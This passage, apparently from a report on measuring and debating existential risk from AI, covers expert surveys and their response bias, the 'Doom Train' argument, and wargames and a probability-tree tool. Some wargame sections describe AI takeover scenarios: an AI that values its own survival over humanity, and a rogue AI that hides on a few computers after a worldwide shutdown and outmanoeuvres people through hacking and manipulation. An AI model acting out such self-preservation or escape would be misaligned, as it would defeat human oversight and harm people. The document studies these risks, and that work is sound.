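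Respondents to the 2024 survey also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio.hu mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. These results are compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of ever happening and still worry more about something that is already happening.

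### The nine in ten who didn't reply

If worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, suggested approaching a random 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each so that a larger share would reply. Paul Christiano asked how large the commenter thought the bias could be.

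For people who started the 2023 survey and gave up, Grace has a worst-case answer. Suppose a fraction m of the starters are missing and all of them would have given lower answers than anyone who stayed. The true median then sits at this point in the answers that remain:

(0.5 − m) / (1 − m)

About 5% of the people who started the survey didn't reach the end, which puts the true median at the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. If another 5% of those who reached the end skipped the extinction question for the same reason, the true median moves to about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles was still 5%, so people dropping out can't have produced the result.

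The same method fails for people who never started the survey, because with 90% of the researchers missing, the formula gives a negative number. The share of all the researchers in 2024 who would give 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5% (10% × 51%), if none of the non-respondents would, to about 95%, if all of them would. Without some assumption about who replies, we can't tell from the survey which side of 10% the median researcher is on.

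A more useful calculation supposes that researchers who would give at least 10% were k times as likely to reply as the others. If s is their share among respondents and p their share among everyone invited, then:

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p), so p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The second column below applies this to the 51% who gave at least 10%, and the third to the 26% who gave at least 25%.

| How much likelier the more worried were to reply | True share at 10% or more | True share at 25% or more |
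| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 51% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 41% | 19% |
| 2 times | 34% | 15% |
| 3 times | 26% | 10% |
| 5 times | 17% | 7% |

The median of 10% is fragile. It would fall if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were just 5% more likely to reply than the rest (k = 1.05). Differences in response rates are much less able to explain the large worried minority. The true share of researchers at 10% or more would be as low as 26% only if about one in five of them replied, compared with one in fifteen of the rest.

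Grace gives several reasons to doubt that k is large. Her 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and only the last of the three pages they could see mentioned extinction. Varying the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations did not systematically change how many people replied. Some groups did reply less often, but this did not always skew the results in the direction critics expect. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as average, and those who replied gave a higher median risk.

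Her best evidence comes from people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety didn't create that median. But the comparison can miss differences between groups. So many people answer 5% that two groups can share that median while differing a good deal in how many of their members say 1% or 20%. The comparison also misses researchers who have barely thought about the subject and ignore such surveys because they find it silly.

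Critics have also asked whether respondents who write 5% mean something far smaller, as the tournament's test with odds might suggest. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Selection may also distort the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI early, and whether that makes them more or less afraid of it depends on their answers to the later steps.

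### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100, assuming first slow and then rapid AI progress. The experts' median was 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid.

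Holding the pace fixed removes one source of disagreement from the answers. Suppose two people both accept those medians, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%. For simplicity, ignore everything between slow and rapid:

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 2% = 9.2%

If a survey collected only totals, one person would appear more than three times as worried as the other, although they agree completely about what each kind of AI progress would lead to. This effect of the assumed pace is about as large as the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, where their median forecasts for a catastrophe on this scale were 12% and 2.13%. But we can't conclude that pace caused that gap, because most of the participants' disagreement about extinction remained when they later assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

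The fivefold difference within LEAP also has several possible causes. Rapid progress leaves more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong, but this explains only part of the difference. If slow progress only delayed dangerous systems from 2030 to 2060, with the same yearly risk afterwards, the experts' 10% would fall to about 6%, rather than the 2% they gave. They must also be assuming that slow progress gives people more time to solve alignment and pass laws, or that it produces weaker systems, or both, but the question doesn't distinguish between these.

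The two conditional answers also don't directly show what experts think about an AI's goals or self-preservation. An expert may arrive at 10% by imagining an AI that resists shutdown, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or a war that AI makes worse. Two experts could therefore give the same pair of answers and reject each other's whole account of the danger. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is also well short of an existential catastrophe. The tournament's experts had thought that only about a quarter of such AI disasters would end in extinction.

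*Bloomberg* reported the panel's results under the question of whether AI will kill us all. According to Insider.gr, its answer was that AI probably won't, but the odds are still worryingly high. That is a fair reading of the two medians, although the answer depends a good deal on how fast the reader expects AI to advance.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Combining conditional risks requires a probability for each pace of AI progress. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) by Murphy and colleagues, seemed to give these probabilities. It presented three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported a 23% probability for the rapid scenario.

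The institute had instead asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, because the scenarios were described too loosely for anyone to score objectively. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected both the report and its announcement after a forum user, titotal, pointed out the error. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

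The two statements would be equivalent only if the panel always voted unanimously. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, this expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert expects 17% to choose it anyway, since the descriptions leave room for judgement. The expected share of votes is:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% = 23.3%

So an expert who answers 23% could believe that rapid progress has a 10% probability. The expert could even put that probability at zero, if they are sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. Anyone who used 23% to weight the later estimates of 2% and 10% would be multiplying a risk by a predicted share of votes rather than by a probability.

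Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Respondents had to pick one of the three, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would be counted with those who expected that scenario. This would make the panel look more confident of progress than it was.

Murphy and colleagues also separate uncertainty from disagreement, which a single group median hides. When experts give ranges as well as best guesses, the variance of their pooled forecast has two parts:

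total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

The first part is each expert's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement among experts. Each made up about half of the total, so even if all the experts came to agree, about half of the total uncertainty, measured this way, would remain.

The panelists disagreed widely about how capable AI would become. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

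### Disasters with and without precautions

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study that varied the assumed response to AI's dangers, whereas LEAP varies the assumed pace of AI. It took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no further AI-specific precautions, and then assuming that they would adopt pragmatic ones.

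Without further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for dangerous AI capabilities. With precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and extreme concentration of power.

The threshold for catastrophe here is much lower than LEAP's, which helps explain why these experts sound far more alarmed. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. Carlsmith required $1 trillion of damage even for a high-impact failure, which comes two steps before existential catastrophe in his argument.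 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent to one another, and that experts who found financial loss easiest to quantify may have focused on it.

Comparing the two scenarios is more informative than looking at either number alone. Many of the experts must believe that human responses work at least partly, because thirteen risks fell below 10% once they assumed precautions. But the category of dangerous capabilities combines misuse, misalignment and accidents. If it stays above 10% with precautions, the experts may doubt that anyone can align AI or stop criminals from using it, and only their written reasons could show which. The percentages are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise, whereas LEAP's are medians.

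### The same danger, put to different people

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who lead or advise organisations working on AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

| People asked | Harm | Deadline | Answer |
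| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2024) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Safety leaders (February 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts (May–June 2026) | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi experts (late 2025) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% without further precautions |

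The first two rows concern nearly the same harm. The safety leaders' question had the stricter deadline, which should lower their answers, but their median was still two and a half times the researchers'. People who think the risk is high are more likely to choose a career reducing it, so we should expect a gap in this direction whichever group is right.

Self-selected audiences can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' general question. Before the speakers began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The organisers had also added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which asks people to assume that nobody intervenes, so both the question and the audience differed from those in AI Impacts' survey.

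Different timelines could explain some of the gap between the safety leaders and the researchers. The leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, while the researchers' was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. LEAP's experts gave a median five times as high when they assumed rapid progress instead of slow, so pace could account for a difference of two and a half times. But neither group estimated the risk for a fixed pace, so a safety leader who expects AGI in 2033 and a researcher who expects it decades later may disagree only about the date. Asking both groups LEAP's two conditional questions would help test this.

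## Scenario workshops and public discussions

LEAP's organisers asked experts how likely a disaster was, but a probability can rest on assumptions that nobody notices. In a workshop, participants also have to describe the events leading up to the disaster or its prevention. A participant who trusts people to switch off a dangerous AI must decide who gives the order, how that person knows the system is dangerous, and what happens in countries that ignore the order.

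### Stops on the Doom Train

Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. He has turned the argument into a train ride. Anyone who doesn't expect doom has to get off the "Doom Train" at one of eleven stops, each a claim that contradicts the case for doom. After debating him live at Manifest, a forecasting festival, one opponent went back through the list and gave most of the claims a probability:

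| Stop | Chance that the claim is true |
| --- | --- |
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| AI developers have a safe process | 20% |
| Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | no answer |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can align superintelligence | 20% |
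| Once they have, peace follows | 80% |
| Misaligned superintelligence will spare people | 1% |
| Belief in doom rests on bad reasoning | "true, but mostly irrelevant" |

The opponent had to reword some of the claims before answering them, changing "soon" to "by 2040" and turning the claim about a safe process into a claim that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it. The sixth claim then looked like a repeat of the fifth.

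People can accept the objection that "AI won't try to conquer the universe" for different reasons. The opponent's 50% consists of 2% for AI with no goals of its own, 40% for AI that is aligned by default and 8% for misaligned AI that doesn't want to expand. Someone else could reach 50% purely by denying that software has goals, and a show of hands on the objection would count the two as agreeing. A year earlier, the opponent would have put alignment by default at about 60%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published evidence of misbehaviour by their own models lowered that estimate, but it would do little to change the mind of someone who denies that software has goals.

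Some stops also depend on others. The opponent gives people a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence and, if they succeed, an 80% chance of a good future. If these were separate exits, the chance of staying on the train past both would be 80% × 20%, or 16%. But the second only helps if people achieve alignment, so the chance of escaping by this route is 20% × 80%, or 16%, which leaves an 84% chance of staying on the train.

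The opponent, a utilitarian, wouldn't mind AI controlling the world as long as it made people happy. Carlsmith could count that future as permanent disempowerment, so he and the opponent might predict the same events but disagree about whether they amounted to an existential catastrophe.

Katja Grace's talk *Will AI end everything?* gives listeners quantities to estimate instead of places to stop. She thinks the short version of the argument fails, because the rest of the world might defeat a few clever AIs with bad goals. What matters to her is how much of the world's thinking, including the thinking done by machines, serves bad ends. She guesses that AI agents will be able to use half of their own thinking for their own goals, and will gain control of a fifth of the thinking done by AI tools. If agents do a fraction a of all AI thinking, the share under their control is:

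0.5a + 0.2(1 − a)

A listener who expects agents to do half of the thinking gets 35%, and one who expects a tenth gets 23%. Doubting that most AI will be agents therefore lowers the answer by only about a third, if the listener accepts Grace's guess about tools. Each listener must then estimate how many of the agents' goals are bad.

In conversation, people can object to the argument for AI risk in ways that no list includes. Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers and activists, invited people who didn't see how AI could seize control to talk with them for 30 to 60 minutes. *AI Safety* (2024) is one sceptic's account of such a call. The sceptic generally accepted their description of the current world, but couldn't imagine a consciousness unlike a human one and thought the argument required one. Stuart Russell's version doesn't, so the sceptic may have rejected an unnecessary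 premise.

The sceptic also doubted that AI systems could greatly outperform whole companies, and this doubt is harder to resolve. People have become much better at working together, but not exponentially better, and the sceptic expected AI systems to run into similar friction. The sceptic also listed ways around it, such as shared goals, faster communication and direct access to each other's memories. A test of how well large teams of AI agents work together would bear on this doubt, but a question about timelines or alignment would not.

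*Why They Disagree* (2025) found a similar pattern in Lex Fridman's podcast interviews. Opposing sides rarely differed over current facts. On existential risk, they differed mainly over forecasts and over what would cause what. Values and definitions mattered more when they discussed AI's effects on human relationships. But podcast guests mostly answer the questions they are asked, so a difference like the one between Carlsmith and Shapira's opponent may never come up unless the host asks whether a happy world run by AI would be a catastrophe.

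### Intelligence Rising

In role-play games, participants act out the later steps of the argument. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came up with one such game, Intelligence Rising, after visiting Oxford in 2017 and joining a three-person role-play about the future of AI. That role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

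Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then works out the results for all the teams at once, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

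Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. One branch covers AI that understands language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all the teams can also lose together.

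Players can't reject step 1 of this argument within the game, because the technology tree assumes that enough research produces the technology. The facilitator settles step 3 for all the players by deciding how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, and different facilitators have handled this differently. The players' own choices mostly concern step 5.

The 43 games often took a similar course. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments and neglected it internally. They also sided with their home countries. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc was losing the race, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which usually happened because governments forced companies to comply.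 Even then, the players found it hard to trust one another and often cheated.

Players disagreed about more than safety. Players running American companies clashed with those running the American government over autonomous weapons, though they generally reached a deal. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. This matters because the facilitators think elections disrupt American policy on AI, and a player who can't imagine the other party's president will be bad at predicting how the government responds.

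The facilitators say running the games made them more worried about war between countries racing to build AI. It also made them more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They still swing between optimism and pessimism about humanity's future.

These patterns are weak evidence about real governments. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up their impressions, and completed record forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. A game that gives rival teams their own victory conditions will also tend to produce races. At least 39 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism conferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the effect on players to a separate evaluation, so their account of the 43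 games doesn't show whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

### When someone plays the AI

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player acts as the AI. The project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players, including the US president, the president's chief of staff, and one player who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

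Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. This method is fair to people who disagree about alignment, since the dice could also have produced an aligned AI. But after a roll like this one, a player who thinks alignment will be easy has to play as if it had failed. Adler also points out that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be.

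*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a game in Washington in which the players shut down AI worldwide after it openly went rogue, and still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, by hacking, manipulating people or some method they hadn't thought of. Their shared judgement about what a superintelligence can do therefore decided the result, and someone who doubted that judgement could watch the same game and conclude that people had won.

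The newsletter's writer thinks the shutdown may have hurt the players' chances because it also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith had disagreed about whether other AIs would protect people. Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is a version of the view that they would. He argues that if people solve alignment, aligned AIs can compete for control just as effectively as rogue ones, so the outcome depends mainly on which side starts with more resources. Players have to decide whether to keep the friendly systems running, as this argument gives them a reason to do, or unplug them on the suspicion that they are misaligned too.

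One participant played two versions of the game that differed mainly in which government was competent and alarmed. When it was the United States, it led an international pause and the humans won easily. When it was China, the AIs won easily, because China had too little computing power and influence to get other countries to agree to a pause. One of the organisers thought China could have bargained harder. Two games with different players can't show how much the outcome depends on the US government, but two people who agree about the technology could easily disagree about step 5 because they have different forecasts for American politics.

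A reader of the participant's account objected that the game had too few AIs. The reader expected thousands or millions of separate AIs, because copies of the same model can have different goals if people give them different instructions. An organiser replied that the game had tried to represent this, but computing power is very unequally distributed. In the game, the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game, where AI advisers could win over nearly everyone who mattered.

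The AI Futures Project reports that people have found the exercise useful for working out how they think AI will develop, but this doesn't show which assumptions players changed. The facilitator could find out by asking everyone to forecast each government's reaction before the first round and again after the last. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes plans for an online version in which language models could play the other characters. The project eventually hopes to reach millions of people with it.

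*Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise that starts after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible. Commentators had similar difficulty explaining the break-ins of summer 2026. A plan for step 5 that depends on a clear warning may fail if officials spend the first weeks arguing about step 3.

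### The concerned disagree about what to fear

A game's designer also chooses the main routes to disaster. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance which routes they considered most likely. Seventy-five replied, a much higher response rate than in the large surveys of AI researchers. The results were published in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

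Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other":

- A single system with the wrong goals becomes far more capable than people and takes control.
- Many AI systems that seek influence spread through society until people can no longer correct them.
- People use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they really want.
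- AI leads to a catastrophic war.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Clarke and his colleagues found that people who all worked on AI risk professionally disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and many were unsure of their own answers. Earlier surveys had mostly compared groups by their overall level of worry. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014 in which people who worked on the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative subjects put the risk at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%.

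Suppose two such researchers each put the total risk at 20%. One attributes 60% of that to a takeover by a single system and 5% to war, while the other reverses those shares. The first therefore thinks there is a 12% chance of such a takeover and a 1% chance of a catastrophic war, and the second puts them at 1% and 12%. Evidence that alignment is easy would reassure the first but hardly affect the second.

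Some of the disagreement may arise because the categories overlap. If AI systems seeking influence start a war, one respondent may file it under war and another under influence-seeking. Clarke and his colleagues warn readers to treat the results only as a rough guide to which scenarios people find plausible. A reader also complained that their definition of an AI catastrophe covered both too much use of AI and too little, such as failing to build an AI that could have prevented some other disaster. The researchers defended combining the two but agreed that they should have explained this in the instructions.

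### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, whose estimate was the highest among Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for 13. Kestin's objections included the suggestion that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

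For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The surveys asked about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. Because the bands are so wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points.

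| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All nine people in the first row who changed their answer moved up. If moving down had been just as likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 512, so random wavering is a poor explanation. Only two of the experts changed their answer, and both moved down, which would happen one time in four by chance.

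None of the ten experts moved up, which clearly distinguishes them from the newcomers but not from other well-informed people. Of the 32 people who already knew a great deal, 7 moved up. If each expert had been equally likely to do so, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none would. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's questions. The experts may also have heard most of Soares's arguments before.

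Field had found that people less familiar with AI safety tended to be less concerned. At Harvard, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before the talk.

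The audience was unusual because people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Another 40 people in the audience answered only the first survey. If many of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the recorded shift in opinion is too large.

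Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, who led the conversation, also wrote the study, so they had an interest in finding that the event worked. They discuss self-selection and social pressure openly, and the answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please a speaker. The audience's confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and they treat this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour spent mostly with one able advocate could make people more confident whether or not the advocate was right.

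An organiser who wants to measure what people believe should influence them as little as possible before they answer, but Soares came to argue a case. The two surveys recorded how answers changed over the evening. Without a comparison group, they can't separate the effect of his arguments from that of sitting in a worried audience. It would help to randomly assign half the audience to hear Soares first and the other half to hear a well-prepared sceptic first, with a survey after each talk and another a few months later.

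The order of arguments may matter a good deal. In AI Impacts' poll of the American public, adding counterarguments made estimates tend to fall instead of rise. A reader of AI Impacts' blog suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, and wondered whether that would just reverse the effect again. If so, the final estimates would mostly depend on which side spoke last.

Reading about AI risk, with no speaker in the room, also makes people more worried. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an earlier online experiment in which readers' average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale after they read essays on the subject. The experimenter hid the writers' names, and two-thirds of readers had no idea whose essay they had read, so the writers' reputations can't explain much of the rise.

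Kestin and Soares asked only about the total risk. A newcomer whose estimate rose from 30% to 50% might have decided that AI will have goals of its own, that alignment is harder than it sounds, or that governments won't act in time. Asking about each of these before and after the talk would have taken a few more minutes and shown which of Soares's arguments people found convincing.

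## Software that finds where two people diverge

Even if Kestin and Soares had asked about each step of the argument, someone would have had to work out which answers mattered to the total. Software can do that arithmetic as people type. In 2026, nine people at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research projects about AI risk, built an online tree for this purpose. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues describe it in *We made a map of the doom debate*. They wanted a structure that anyone could accept, from LeCun, whose estimate of the risk they gave as below 0.01%, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at above 99.99%. Because people that far apart agree on little except mathematics, the team made every part of the tree a probability.

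### Four splits

Users first choose which danger they are discussing, such as existential catastrophe or everyone's death, and a deadline, such as 30 years from now. They then divide the possible futures four times:

1. AI makes the danger more likely, or it doesn't. A nuclear war that AI did nothing to encourage belongs on the "doesn't" side, as does any future in which AI makes people safer.
2. If AI adds to the danger, the danger comes from many AI systems or mainly from one.
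3. If it comes from one, that system has an internal model of the danger or lacks one. A missile-warning system with authority to retaliate could start a nuclear war without representing what such a war is.
4. If the system has such a model, it expects the danger it is causing or doesn't.

Before building the tree, the team had thought little about the possibility that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI would make a terrible mistake. They now think this is much more likely than they did before. To explain why, they imagine a chimpanzee arguing that humans are clever enough to reach the moon, so they would never be foolish enough to change their own planet's climate.

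The splits produce five kinds of world, and the user enters the risk of catastrophe in each. At every split, the software takes a weighted average of the two branches, using the same rule as in the conditional trees, and passes the result up.

Someone who has no opinion about the lower splits can enter a risk higher up, and the software will ignore everything below it.

Because the total is an average, dividing the future more finely doesn't lower it the way splitting an argument into more premises can. A person who enters 50% everywhere gets a total of 50%, whereas 50% for each of Cappelen and colleagues' four barriers gave 6.25%. But the reset button also returns every box to 50%, so a user who then fills in only some of the boxes has in effect accepted a very high risk in the others.

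### A comparison of two views

Nadia and Oscar are invented, and so are their numbers.

| | Nadia | Oscar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes catastrophe more likely | 80% | 40% |
| If so, the danger comes from many AIs | 50% | 50% |
| A single dangerous AI has a model of the danger | 75% | 75% |
| An AI with such a model expects the danger | 50% | 50% |
| Risk if AI doesn't make catastrophe more likely | 5% | 5% |
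| Risk from many AIs | 10% | 20% |
| Risk from one AI without a model of the danger | 10% | 10% |
| Risk from one AI that has a model but doesn't expect the danger | 20% | 20% |
| Risk from one AI that expects the danger | 80% | 20% |
| **Overall risk** | **21%** | **10.5%** |

Nadia's total builds up from the bottom of the tree:

- One AI with a model of the danger: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%
- One AI of any kind: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%
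- All worlds where AI adds to the danger: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%
- All worlds: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%

The sensitivity analysis shows how many points the total moves when an entry moves by one point (the derivative of the total with respect to that entry). Nadia gives a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) to a world where the danger comes from many AIs, so each point of risk she adds there raises her total by 0.4 points. Each point she adds for an AI that expects the danger raises it by only 0.15 points (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5).

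The crux analysis also takes account of how far apart the two people are. It gives each person the other's value for one entry and shows how their total changes:

| Entry exchanged | Nadia's total with Oscar's value | Oscar's total with Nadia's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes catastrophe more likely | 21% → 13% | 10.5% → 16% |
| Risk from many AIs | 21% → 25% | 10.5% → 8.5% |
| Risk from one AI that expects the danger | 21% → 12% | 10.5% → 15% |

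The last entry is the best one for Oscar to try to change Nadia's mind about. Her total moves only 0.15 points for each point of change in that entry, but they are 60 points apart on it, so adopting his answer would move her total by 9 points. Nadia would do better to start with whether AI makes catastrophe more likely at all, because that entry moves Oscar's total most.

If Nadia and Oscar came to agree about the risk in a world with many AIs, they would disagree more about the total risk, because Nadia is more worried than Oscar overall but less worried about this kind of world. If he persuaded her to accept his 20%, her total would rise to 25% and the gap between their totals would grow from 10.5 points to 14.5. If she persuaded him instead, his total would fall and the gap would grow to 12.5. Two people could therefore settle a question honestly and end up disagreeing more about the total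 risk.

The effects of changing each value separately also don't add up to the gap. For Nadia, they sum to a net fall of 13 points, but adopting all three of Oscar's values together would lower her total by 10.5, because the entries multiply one another. A gap could be divided exactly among Carlsmith's premises only because his total was a single product.

Users can enter a range for each probability instead of a single number. The software can draw each value independently, which the team recommends, or show the worst case. Independent draws let errors cancel out, but real errors may not cancel. If Nadia has overestimated how hard AI is to control, she has probably overestimated the risk in several branches, so her true uncertainty is wider than the software reports.

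### Questions missing from the tree

Readers of the post by Herrington and colleagues complained that the tree left out the questions they cared about most. One listed how fast AI will improve once it becomes very capable, whether today's alignment techniques will work on later systems, and whether governments will start to take extinction seriously. Another, whose own estimate depended mainly on whether countries agree to a strong ban and how hard alignment is, saw no connection between the tree's last two splits and forecasting the risk.

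The team replied that the split about internal models came from realising that "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They said that users can change the deadline to discuss timelines, and that some parts of any shared structure will be essential to some people and meaningless to others.

Changing the deadline doesn't answer the question about speed, because two people can both consider the next 30 years while one expects the dangerous period to last a month and the other a decade. Users also still have to answer the missing questions silently when they enter the five risks. Oscar may put the risk from an AI that expects catastrophe at only 20% because he thinks alignment techniques will restrain it, or because he trusts governments to shut it down. The crux analysis would lead him and Nadia to that line of the table but wouldn't show them which reason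 he had.

*Map of AI Futures*, another interactive flowchart, does include alignment and a pause in development. One user found that a single probability for alignment wasn't enough, because a solution seemed far more likely after a pause than in the near term. The calculator in *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone, take this* avoids this problem by letting users draw and connect their own boxes. But two people who do this separately may have no boxes in common, and they can't compare values until they agree on a structure.

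Builders also tend to add more detail on the subjects they know. At the same camp, participants built a version together that started from "Dangerous AI occurs". According to *are we locked into p(doom)*, written by one of them, the branch on the model's capacity had about a dozen subdivisions. The branch on the outside world had two: human policy that favours development and a continuing ability to develop AI. One could argue that both were already certain. Anyone who disagreed mainly about what governments would do had almost nowhere to record it.

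### Premises taken from podcast transcripts

These tools need people to enter numbers. The management researchers Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak instead used language models in *Why They Disagree* to extract the premises from what guests had said on Lex Fridman's podcast. They published a first version in December 2025 and a much larger one in September 2026. The larger version covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

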